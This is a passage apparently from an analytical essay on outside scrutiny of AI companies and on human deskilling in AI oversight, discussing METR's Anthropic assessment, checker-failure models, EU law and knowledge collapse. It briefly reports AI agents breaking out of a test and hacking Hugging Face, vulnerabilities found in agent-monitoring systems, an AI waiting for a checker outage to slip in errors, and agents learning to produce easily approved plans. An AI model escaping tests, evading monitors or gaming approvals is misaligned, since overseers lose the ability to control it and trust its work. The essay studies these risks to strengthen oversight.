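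Skill did not make up for missing records, even for people who study the subject full time. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Access would have been of limited use without expertise. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, Anthropic's staff said on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but an inexperienced visitor might have reported that Anthropic was progressing 12 times faster. Faster individual work may not speed up progress by as much, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run to finish, and the result may be useless.

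An earlier review shows the same kind of expertise. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR criticised the sample size and question framing of the company's staff survey about the model, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. But it judged that the company's report did not establish this, which many readers would have missed because the conclusion was correct.

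METR could examine and publish only what Anthropic agreed to. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that division, so the public learned nothing about it.

Anthropic could also redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but the company cut most of the evidence they had found most informative. Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it cut this material because it could help other developers go faster.

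That reason is hard to dismiss, because if the details would speed up Anthropic's competitors, publishing them could worsen the problem METR was investigating. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Otherwise, readers might have mistaken the index for the whole case.

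### The August risk report

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic had told the public with what the company believed internally. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the public version of the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic said that AI wrote most of its code and had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two, and that it thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that calling this "roughly two" would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

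The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was hardly a lie. But the company's threshold was also a factor of two, and readers could not know how close that threshold was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

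METR published both documents on 5 November. Anthropic had already told prospective investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and on 10 November it said in an amended filing that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models. The sequence shows that the outsiders were asking about the right thing, though not that METR changed the company's mind.

Even a very skilled reader could not have found the understatement in the August report, because the report didn't include the numbers that revealed it. More practice, which might help the lawyer with her contracts, would not have helped that reader.

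### A committee asks for the evidence

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report, but the company refused. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, broadly accepts METR's conclusions, calls the findings serious and concedes that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

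Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day, 4 December. He accepted that there was a case against publishing the report, but wrote that this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne seems right about this. Anthropic objected that publication could help its competitors, but a confidential copy would reveal much less to them. There would still be some risk of a leak, but Anthropic already accepted that risk when it gave METR access.

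Committee members might struggle to interpret what they received. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it. But the committee could choose its own advisers, so someone other than METR would judge the same evidence. At present the public has only METR's interpretation and Anthropic's agreement with it.

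Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. A subpoena could compel the company to hand over evidence, but Congress would still have to find people who could understand it.

### Public institutes and hired auditors

The British government employs some people with the knowledge to check AI companies. It set aside an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written parliamentary answer about Anthropic, the minister Chris Elmore said that the institute tests the world's most capable models before companies release them and has strong relationships with their developers.

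The institute needs those relationships as long as the companies' commitments are voluntary. In her letter, written after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Onwurah asks the government whether such commitments are still enough. Testing before release also addresses a narrower question than METR's. It can show what a finished model does, but it reveals little about how much an unreleased model is already helping to build its successor.

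The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline is for implementing a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI).

How much these auditors add will depend on the terms they work under. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also announces that a METR team has access much like an employee's and that Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. An auditor at another company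 could have similar access and still be unable to publish its most important findings.

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026, a large sum for a nonprofit, so money seems to be less of a problem than one might expect. But METR depends on the companies for access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team evaluating Anthropic had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. This was a sensible precaution, but such conflicts can recur because people with the skills to evaluate Anthropic are often qualified to work there.

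Expertise is somewhat concentrated among the outsiders too. METR has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. That help gives the AI Office a source of expertise other than the companies it regulates, and reliance on those companies was the World Economic Forum's concern. But if METR's methods have a flaw, several companies and governments could make the same mistake.

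### What outsiders can do without permission

Some companies release models that anyone can download. In December 2026, the writer and researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from test scores that the best of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Three months is a short delay for most kinds of research. With a downloaded model, a university can repeat an experiment as often as it can pay for, change the model's internal settings and publish everything. The developer can't withdraw access if it dislikes the results.

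Downloadable models let outsiders study advanced AI, which weakens the claim that only a few companies can understand it. They are most useful for questions about how AI models behave in general. A hospital that uses a closed model needs to know how that model behaves, because a downloadable one may fail on different patients. Downloading a model also doesn't reveal how its developer trained it or what the company is using internally.

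The delay matters more when progress is fast. If METR's estimate applies to the leading companies generally, three months now bring as much progress on well-specified tasks as six months did before October 2025. Raschka compared downloadable models with models the public can use. Downloadable models are further behind the strongest unreleased models, which were the subject of METR's most important evidence.

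Published research helps outsiders too. The research group Epoch AI designed the index that Anthropic adapted, so others can dispute how METR used it. METR also tests public models and publishes the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Evaluators will need new tests as the old ones become too easy. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, wants those tests to be repeatable. If a second group can run the same test on the same model, readers don't have to rely on one evaluator's judgement.

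AI makes small teams more capable. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. This may partly explain how the equivalent of two and a half people got through so much material in eleven weeks. But the company under examination supplied the tool, and METR would need someone able to notice if Claude misread a table of Anthropic's training data. Repeating the analysis with another company's model would catch some of these errors, if Anthropic agreed to share its confidential data with that company. METR could avoid most of the confidentiality problem by running a downloaded model on its own computers.

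### How much of this is deskilling

METR's experience suggests that outsiders can find problems at AI companies when they get access, and that workplace deskilling is not the main obstacle to outside checks. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had done much the same at OpenAI.

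These successes came from an unusually expert organisation, so they don't show that enough people have this expertise. The American companies' search for auditors may be better evidence. If they struggle to find any, pay could still be the reason, since a good candidate can probably earn more by joining an AI company than by auditing one. The evidence for deskilling would be stronger if well-paid applicants could not find errors in a model's test results without AI, but applicants with similar training could a few years earlier. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

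Deskilling could still leave fewer evaluators later. Evaluators need to read code and judge statistical arguments, which people often learn to do in junior jobs that companies are now filling less often. Secrecy and deskilling might then reinforce each other, because by the time a government won the right to inspect a company, it could lack people able to do the inspection.

METR's skills also cover only part of what society needs to check. Its staff can estimate how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but they are unlikely to know whether a model has applied a Northern European country's depreciation rules correctly. Even if Anthropic published all its records, someone would need to know those rules, and at AccComp the accountants who were supposed to know them had stopped learning them.

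## How much human skill to keep for when the automated checker fails

An organisation that wants to avoid AccComp's mistake can pay people to stay in practice, but it has to decide how much practice is enough. In September 2026, Gan and Gan, an economist and a researcher at Redwood Research, published a model of that decision. In the model, an organisation may let its staff lose most of their skill even if it foresees the loss and pays for all the harm caused by the errors it misses. It keeps less skill when its automated checker is better.

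### How the model works

Before a change goes live, a team that maintains an important software service, for example, can check it using basic evidence that needs no special training (such as simple tests), an automated checker and its reviewers' expertise. In the model, each source contributes a separate amount of evidence, these amounts add up, and a team with a larger total catches more errors.

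In each period the team loses a fixed share of its expertise and builds more through practice and training. Practice means doing some of the routine work by hand, which is slower than leaving it to AI. The organisation chooses the amounts of practice and training that minimise its long-run costs, including both the cost of maintaining skill and the expected harm from missed errors.

The checker sometimes stops supplying evidence. The service may be down, or the software may have changed so much that the checker no longer covers part of it. The team then has only the basic evidence and the expertise its people have kept.

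### Why a better checker can mean less skill

Extra evidence is worth less to a team that already has plenty, so human expertise adds less when the automated checker is strong. Suppose a team with little expertise left adds one more unit of it. By the model's formula, that unit raises the share of errors the team catches while the checker is working from about 53% to 64% with the weakest checker that Gan and Gan simulate, and from 99.3% to 99.5% with the best.

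During an interruption, the same unit would raise detection from 21.5% to about 37%. But interruptions are uncommon, so a team with an excellent checker usually gets little from its training budget. It saves money by training less, even though it knows what will happen when the checker fails.

The table gives simulated values for three teams, each after a long stretch without interruptions. Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration and did not estimate them from any real organisation.

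| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

When the best checker fails, its team catches little more than the 12.6% of errors that people with no training in the task would catch. The team starts rebuilding its skill at once. It begins more than 53 percentage points behind the team with the weakest checker, and after ten periods it is 6 points behind.

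The best checker is still worth using. In a long simulation that includes the interruptions, its team misses 8.8% of errors, while the team with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. If both teams begin with the same skill, the total cost per period, in the model's own units, is 0.70 with the best checker and 1.84 with the weakest. Automated airliners involve a similar tradeoff, since they crash less often even if their pilots are out of practice.

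Someone who cares only about the total harm should therefore buy the best checker and accept the bad periods when it fails. A hospital or a payments network may be unable to accept them, and could set a minimum standard for detection during an interruption. In the simulation, requiring the team to be able to catch at least half of all errors at any time adds about 15% to the cost of using the best checker, bringing the total to 0.81, still well below the middle checker's 1.20. If real costs were similar, an organisation could have both an excellent checker and a usable reserve of skill, but it would have to choose to pay for the reserve.

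Many organisations also have a weaker incentive to keep expertise than the ones in the table, because their customers bear part of the harm. When Gan and Gan assume that the organisation with the middle checker pays for only 30% of the damage, it keeps less than a quarter as much expertise, and its detection rate at the start of an interruption falls from 50% to 23%.

### How good the reviewers would have to be

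A target for detecting faults determines how much skill a reviewer needs. In a simple model, the reviewer gives every proposed change a suspicion score and rejects those above a cut-off. Faulty changes score higher on average than sound ones, but the two sets of scores follow bell curves of the same shape that overlap. The reviewer's sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

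Suppose an organisation wants its reviewers to catch 90% of faulty changes while wrongly rejecting only 5% of sound ones. The cut-off for rejection then has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the average for sound changes, and the average for faulty changes has to be another 1.282 above the cut-off. The required sensitivity is the sum of the two unrounded figures, 2.926.

In the model, the amount of evidence is the square of the sensitivity, so the target sensitivity of 2.926 requires 8.56 units. Basic evidence supplies 0.25 units, and expertise must supply the other 8.31. The team with the middle checker has 2.46 units of expertise, less than a third of what it needs. The team with the best checker has 0.48 and would need about 17 times as much.

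Reviewers can also catch more errors by being more suspicious. If the organisation lets them wrongly reject 20% of sound changes during an interruption, the team with the best checker catches 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%, with no extra skill. Reaching the 90% target then requires 4.26 units of expertise, about half as much as otherwise. That rejection rate might be acceptable for a week, though it would be intolerable as a permanent policy.

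### Lasting until new training helps

If an organisation waits until the checker fails to retrain its staff, the training will take time to have any effect. Suppose a team needs 1 unit of expertise to meet its target, loses 10% of its expertise each period, and first benefits from new training four periods after the checker fails. If it starts with exactly 1 unit, it has 0.9 in the next period, then 0.81, then 0.729, so it meets its target only in the first of the four periods before the training takes effect.

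To have 1 unit left after three rounds of loss, the team must start with 1/0.9³ = 1.372 units, or 37% more than the target. This margin grows quickly with the delay. If new training took eight periods to help, the team would have to start with 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.09 units.

The team needs a smaller margin of skill if the checker comes back sooner, if people regain skill by doing the checks themselves during the interruption, or if some trainees are already close to qualifying. A firm that has stopped hiring juniors has no such trainees, so it would need to keep more skill among its senior staff.

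### Where the model could be wrong

The main result depends on the assumption that skill and the checker are substitutes, meaning that a better checker makes skill less useful while the checker works. In the model, they are substitutes whenever the organisation tolerates wrongly rejecting more than about 2.3% of sound cases, and also under stricter limits if the checker catches at least half of the errors without expert help. The assumption is therefore fairly safe for good checkers, provided the model describes them correctly.

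Some real tools may work differently. A checker that lists forty possible bugs is most useful to someone who can tell which three matter, and a more thorough version might make that person more valuable. An organisation could check this by testing reviewers of different ability with and without the checker. If the checker adds more evidence for skilled reviewers than for less skilled ones, skill and the checker are complements, and the model's prediction may fail. In the customer-support study, the least skilled agents gained the most from AI, which suggests that AI substituted for skill. But that study measured how well agents helped customers, and the same pattern may not hold for catching the AI's errors.

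Human reviewers and the checker may also work together less well than the table assumes. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Most of the experiments behind this finding used simpler systems than today's, and their results varied widely. But if reviewers sometimes overrule correct warnings, the 99.3% in the table is too high. And if reviewers simply approve whatever the checker approves, their skill matters only when the checker fails. In that case, as Gan and Gan acknowledge, making the checker more accurate would not by itself reduce the value of skill.

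The rate at which skill fades is another guess. The simulated teams lose 15% of their expertise per period, but a period has no fixed length, so a ten-period recovery could take a bearable ten days or a disastrous ten years. The evidence on fading is mixed. Pilots lost track of navigation without practice, but the Norwegian and Japanese colonoscopy studies found no lasting loss. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But a student with a calculator still has to work out what to calculate, and an AI system can take over that part too.

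The simulated checker is also unavailable a fifth of the time, and a typical interruption lasts about eight periods. Many commercial services are far more reliable, and in the model, rarer interruptions would give an organisation even less reason to keep skilled people. A minimum standard has an advantage here because it can be set without estimating how often a rare failure will happen. It also protects better against an attacker, or an AI system, that waits for an interruption before introducing an error. But Gan and Gan concede that an attacker could choose a type of error the standard doesn't cover.

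The model deals only with failures that people have recognised, which is its most serious limitation for oversight. At AccComp, nobody knew that a check had disappeared until the tax agency and clients asked questions. Gan and Gan suggest regularly testing the checker on new cases with known errors, which could reveal that it has stopped working properly.

Organisations can test their people in the same way, but small tests are imprecise. With 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones, an organisation could tell whether its reviewers were far below the 90% target, but not detect the loss from a single period without practice. A law firm might find 200 suitable contracts once a year, but it would probably need to combine results from several years or many lawyers to detect a slow decline.

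### Getting through without a human reserve

Keeping skilled people in reserve is only one way to cope when the automated checker fails. Gan and Gan note that an organisation may need few or none of them if a second checker still supplies enough evidence, or if the organisation can delay the decision, suspend the service or bring in outside experts in time.

Even a mediocre second checker could help a lot. By the model's formula, a backup as good as the weakest checker in the simulation would raise the least practised team's initial detection rate from 21.5% to about 53%, assuming the backup fails independently of the main checker. Two checkers that rely on the same faulty reference material will miss the same errors, and two services in the same data centre may go down together.

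Delay is the easiest option when the work can wait. A law firm can leave a supply contract unsigned until tomorrow, and a software team can keep running the old version of its product. Delay works badly when the interruption is long, because the backlog grows. The crew of an airliner whose autopilot has just disconnected cannot delay at all. Suspending a service can also do harm, as it would if a welfare office stopped making payments because it could no longer check them.

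These options seem better than keeping skilled people in reserve for most office work, where a day's delay does little damage. The case for keeping them in practice is strongest where the work can't stop and there is no independent checker.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but sets no skill level for the overseers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it. When a system identifies people from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, though policing and border control may be exempt.

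According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. Neither article explains how to maintain that competence or how to test what the overseers can do without AI. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear standards for effective oversight as an unsolved problem.

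Article 26 could cause the kind of interruption that Gan and Gan describe. An organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk, even when staff use it as instructed, must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system. A hospital that suspends a diagnostic system for this reason will immediately need doctors who can diagnose without it. The Act can therefore require an organisation to stop using an AI system without having required it to prepare for working without one.

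The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by European product-safety laws. If a type of system is already on the market by then, providers can keep selling it without extra obligations unless its design changes significantly.

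The same amendment weakened a duty that covers AI systems in general. Providers and users must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An accounting program or a tool that drafts supply contracts would probably not count as high-risk, so this weaker duty is the main one for much of the office work where people might lose skill.

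A regulator could define "necessary competence" more precisely by borrowing from the rules for reactor operators. Gan and Gan propose a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests without the AI, and supervised work for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to catch, because hours of practice don't show what someone has learned. This seems sensible for a hospital or a bank, but would heavily burden a small firm that uses one high-risk system to screen job applications.

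### Skilled people can still oversee badly

Keeping people skilled would not solve one problem with human oversight, which appeared in government well before today's AI. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 relied on officials' discretion to depart from a machine's advice, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

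Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one without reading it. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police checking a live facial recognition system thought the matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. Several studies of American courts found that judges frequently overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. None of the seven documents precisely defined "meaningful" involvement.

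Nothing in these examples suggests that the judges had lost their skill. They had the experience and authority to disagree with the algorithm, but still tended to make the outcome worse. So a legal requirement for practised, competent overseers can fail even if everyone meets it. But Green also cites a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. And most of the research concerns risk scores and similar predictions, which may be harder to check than a contract or a piece of code.

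Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it, by publishing evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works. The agency could not go ahead without public review and approval. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, because at present a government can name a human reviewer and assume the problem is solved. But a test before adoption measures the reviewers while they are still in practice, so the agency would have to repeat it every year or two to catch a later loss of skill.

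### Exercises, planted errors and breaks

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents damages people's ability to oversee them. An agent takes many steps quickly and keeps asking for permission, until the user tires and starts approving everything. If the developer trains the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve, whether or not they are good.

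Some of their remedies would preserve skill. People would regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Managers would plant known errors in the agent's output and arrange a break or retraining for anyone who missed them. Other remedies address attention and incentives. Reviewers would write down their own view before seeing the agent's, take enforced breaks, and work without targets that reward fast approval. Nobody would be allowed to give an approval they benefit from.

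The evidence for these remedies is uneven, and nobody has tested them together. The studies of pilots give some support to unaided practice, because pilots who had recently flown by hand tended to do it better. Exercises can also work. Gan and Gan cite a review in which medical students who practised deliberately on simulators learned specific skills better than those with traditional training. But the airline pilots who had rehearsed confusing instrument readings did no better than others when they met unfamiliar ones, so exercises need varied and surprising faults.

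Having reviewers commit to a view first is also promising, because experiments have found that making people think before they see or accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them do this. An employer would therefore probably have to require this step and accept slower work.

Teaching people about automation bias looks much less effective. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to notice when their attention is slipping, and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. But a 2010 research review cited by Gan and Gan found that neither training nor instructions had prevented the bias, even among experts. An organisation could therefore comply with this part of the law by giving everyone a course that has very little effect.

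Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching for reviewers who spend less time on each approval or stop asking for more information. They present the second signal as their own new idea, and they warn that managers could use such data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who knew about the monitoring could also leave a plan open without reading it. A test with planted errors is harder to cheat, because the reviewer has to find them.

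The paper is less careful about how much AI harms thinking in general. It twice cites a brain-scan study of people who wrote essays with a chatbot as evidence of harm. Margondai and colleagues point out that the study had only 54 participants and that other researchers have published criticisms of its analysis. The argument for planted errors doesn't depend on that study.

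## Do losses in many workplaces add up to a weaker society?

A law firm can plant errors in its contracts to measure how many its own lawyers catch, but this doesn't measure whether other people, such as the supplier's lawyers, an insurer or a judge, would catch them. Society's ability to notice that an AI system is wrong depends on all of these people together, and a group can do much better or much worse than you would expect from its members' individual skill.

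### Ten checkers and one tool

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system makes a mistake and ten people at different organisations each have a 30% chance of noticing it. Their chances are independent, so one person's miss doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. At least one person therefore catches the mistake about 97% of the time, even though each person alone would miss it 70% of the time.

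Now suppose each person's chance of catching a mistake falls to 20%. The group still catches 89% of mistakes, but the share that everyone misses nearly quadruples, from 2.8% to 10.7%. Adding six people of the same reduced ability would bring that share back to 2.8%.

Sharing a tool can do much more damage. Suppose all ten people rely on the same software to find problems, and it misses this mistake. Each of them might then have only a 5% chance of noticing it, and the group would catch it 40% of the time. It would take about 70 such people to get back to 97%.

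The tool may still be worth having. If it catches 95% of all mistakes and the ten people catch 40% of the rest, together they again catch about 97%. But a mistake that escapes them once has a 60% chance of escaping the next time too, compared with 3% for the ten independent checkers, so the same error could harm many organisations before anyone notices.

A few strong checkers can replace many weak ones. Two experts who each catch 70% of mistakes together catch 91%, slightly more than ten people who each catch 20%. But if both experts learned from the same software and miss the same things, the pair catches only 70%. Even if they miss different things, their combined rate falls from 91% to 58% if each is willing to report only half of what he or she finds. If they report everything but have time to read only one contract in ten, they catch about 9% of all the mistakes.

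So a society that loses very little average skill could still oversee AI badly if everyone uses the same tool, while one that loses a lot could still oversee it well. How much the tools differ therefore matters a great deal. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge*, asked 27 language models about 155 topics and measured the variety of factual claims in the answers. Variety had risen substantially over three years, but every model's answers were less varied than the results of a simple web search, and larger models' answers were less varied than smaller ones'. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) tested groups of models that repeatedly trained on their own output, and found that differences between the models limited the damage. Neither study measured whether different models miss the same errors when they check someone's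 work. The programmer's logs in which another company's model found serious bugs after Claude's review address that question more directly, but they are much rougher evidence.

### When people stop valuing a skill

The arithmetic treats each checker's ability as fixed, but people learn from one another. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, argues that skill takes long practice, usually with a mentor, and that learners also learn from others to see the skill as worth having. Tools influence what people practise by making some activities easy and giving people little reason to attempt others. Ferdman thinks it unrealistic to expect individuals to keep practising through willpower alone when AI takes over many activities at once. If enough people stop caring about mastery, newcomers have no one to teach them and little reason to learn.

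This would make losses add up over time. A law firm where two partners still draft by hand has two people today who can check AI drafts well, but it may have none in twenty years if its trainees think learning to draft is pointless.

Ferdman's own distinction between core human capacities and particular skills is a good objection to using the argument this way. The paper is about capacities such as the ability to reason, create and form relationships, and Ferdman writes that losing a skill like coding "may be innocuous". But overseeing AI depends on skills of that kind. The main example is people who let an AI assistant plan their lives, who could still be excellent at spotting a wrong depreciation figure. Ferdman also counts the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence of deskilling, although a change in patients could explain that result.

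There is little data on how widespread the losses are. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used a language model to generate scenarios of what could go wrong if AI agents took part in 2,078 job tasks. Erosion of workers' skills and oversight made up 21.3% of the resulting scenarios, and workers in ten of the jobs rated a sample from their own roles as plausible. But only 233 of the 8,589 scenarios described something that had already happened. GPT-4o-mini generated all the others, so the 21.3% may partly reflect the kinds of scenario that model tends to produce.

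### Models of knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) uses a mathematical model to explore how sensible individual choices could leave everyone knowing less. It starts from the tendency of language models to give answers near the centre of what they learned from, leaving out rarer ideas. People in the model choose between traditional ways of learning and a cheaper AI-assisted one. When AI makes learning 20% cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times as far from the truth as they would with no discount. That would hurt oversight if people needed the rarer ideas to recognise an unusual error.

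The figure of 2.3 comes from the model's default settings, so it isn't a forecast. Peterson also points out that people may look for unusual sources if they think these are worth the trouble. Investigative journalists and short sellers make a living this way. Wright and colleagues found a rise in variety, which is another reason for doubt, although the gap with web search gives Peterson some support.

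In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. For example, a lawyer needs to understand why contracts specify who pays for late shipments, and to know that a particular supplier is often late in winter. Each kind of knowledge makes the other more useful, and people usually acquire both through the same effort.

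When a lawyer works through a hard contract, some of what she learns spreads to colleagues and eventually to the whole profession. She does all the work but gets only part of the benefit, so even without AI, people put in less effort than would be best for everyone. If an AI tells her what to do about the contract, she has even less reason to make that effort. Her decisions improve at first, but the profession's general knowledge goes out of date faster than people add to it. This makes further learning less rewarding and leaves the AI with less to draw on. In the theoretical model behind this argument, general knowledge eventually falls to zero if people cut their effort sharply in response to AI and the AI is accurate enough.

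Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the process to one equation, and extend it to allow for knowledge that AI produces:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe + γA

G is the present stock of general knowledge and G′ is the stock in the next period. The share δ is lost each period, human effort e adds knowledge at the rate λ, and the AI's output A adds it at the rate γ. As an invented example, suppose a profession has 100 units of knowledge, loses 10% a year and gains 10 units a year from its members' effort, so the stock is stable. If AI halves their effort, they add only 5 units a year and the stock shrinks towards 50. People have less reason to learn as the stock shrinks, so their effort may fall further, which would shrink the stock even more. But if the AI also adds 5 units a year, the stock stays at 100.

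The main version of the original model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this its most vulnerable assumption, and cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The algorithms that AI discovered in autumn 2026 make the assumption look weaker still. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that generates its own data, and find that some knowledge then survives a collapse. But oversight could still suffer, because if most new knowledge in a field comes from AI, people may have to use the AI's own findings to judge whether it is right.

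Another weakness is that nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort. Kallel and El Louadi expect doctors, lawyers and engineers to keep learning because of licensing, liability and reputation. Many probably will, but the accountants at AccComp were legally responsible for their tax reports and still stopped following the calculations.

The model also has no overlapping generations. *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, a response by Robbins, argues that including them would change the results on whether knowledge collapses. Experienced people who learned before AI can pass on what they know for decades, but they need someone to pass it on to, so the falling employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI weakens this protection.

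The most relevant data come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The programmers may have moved to private chats and company wikis, in which case the knowledge still exists. But other programmers can't read or correct a private chat, so the move could weaken collective oversight even if each programmer learns as much as before.

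One remedy in the model is to make AI's advice deliberately less accurate, so that people keep learning. But Kallel and El Louadi note that no company has much reason to make its product worse than its competitors'. The other remedy, better ways to pool what people have learned, always helps in the model and seems far more practical. This pooling probably shouldn't rely on a single global AI system. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, another theoretical paper, that people learn less well about at least one subject when one global system replaces specialised local ones.

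### Institutions that no longer need people's work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work. Much of people's influence is less visible than voting or boycotting a company. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending, funded mostly by wages, makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies therefore have to take into account what ordinary people want, and governments depend on the taxes people pay.

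If AI does most of the work, this influence weakens. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies can also use their growing wealth to push laws and public opinion towards replacing more people. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose control, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

Workers can be a check on a system for the same reason. At the Lynn engine works, for example, managers left the operators' overrides unlocked because good parts depended on them. If the machines had not needed operators, the workers' complaints would have carried much less weight. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that people and firms will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, even before it can, so never-skilling could begin early.

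It is doubtful that institutions serve people mainly because they need their labour. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these governments also depend on millions of working voters who expect to grow old. They say the effect of needing people's labour is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it, but for the same reason nobody can test how large it is. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while many jobs still needed people, people would keep much of their influence.

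Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, deskilling may not be the cause. A fully skilled workforce would lose its bargaining power if AI did the same work for less. Training everyone to check AI's output would help them notice mistakes, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to listen to them.

### Specialists, freed time and help from AI

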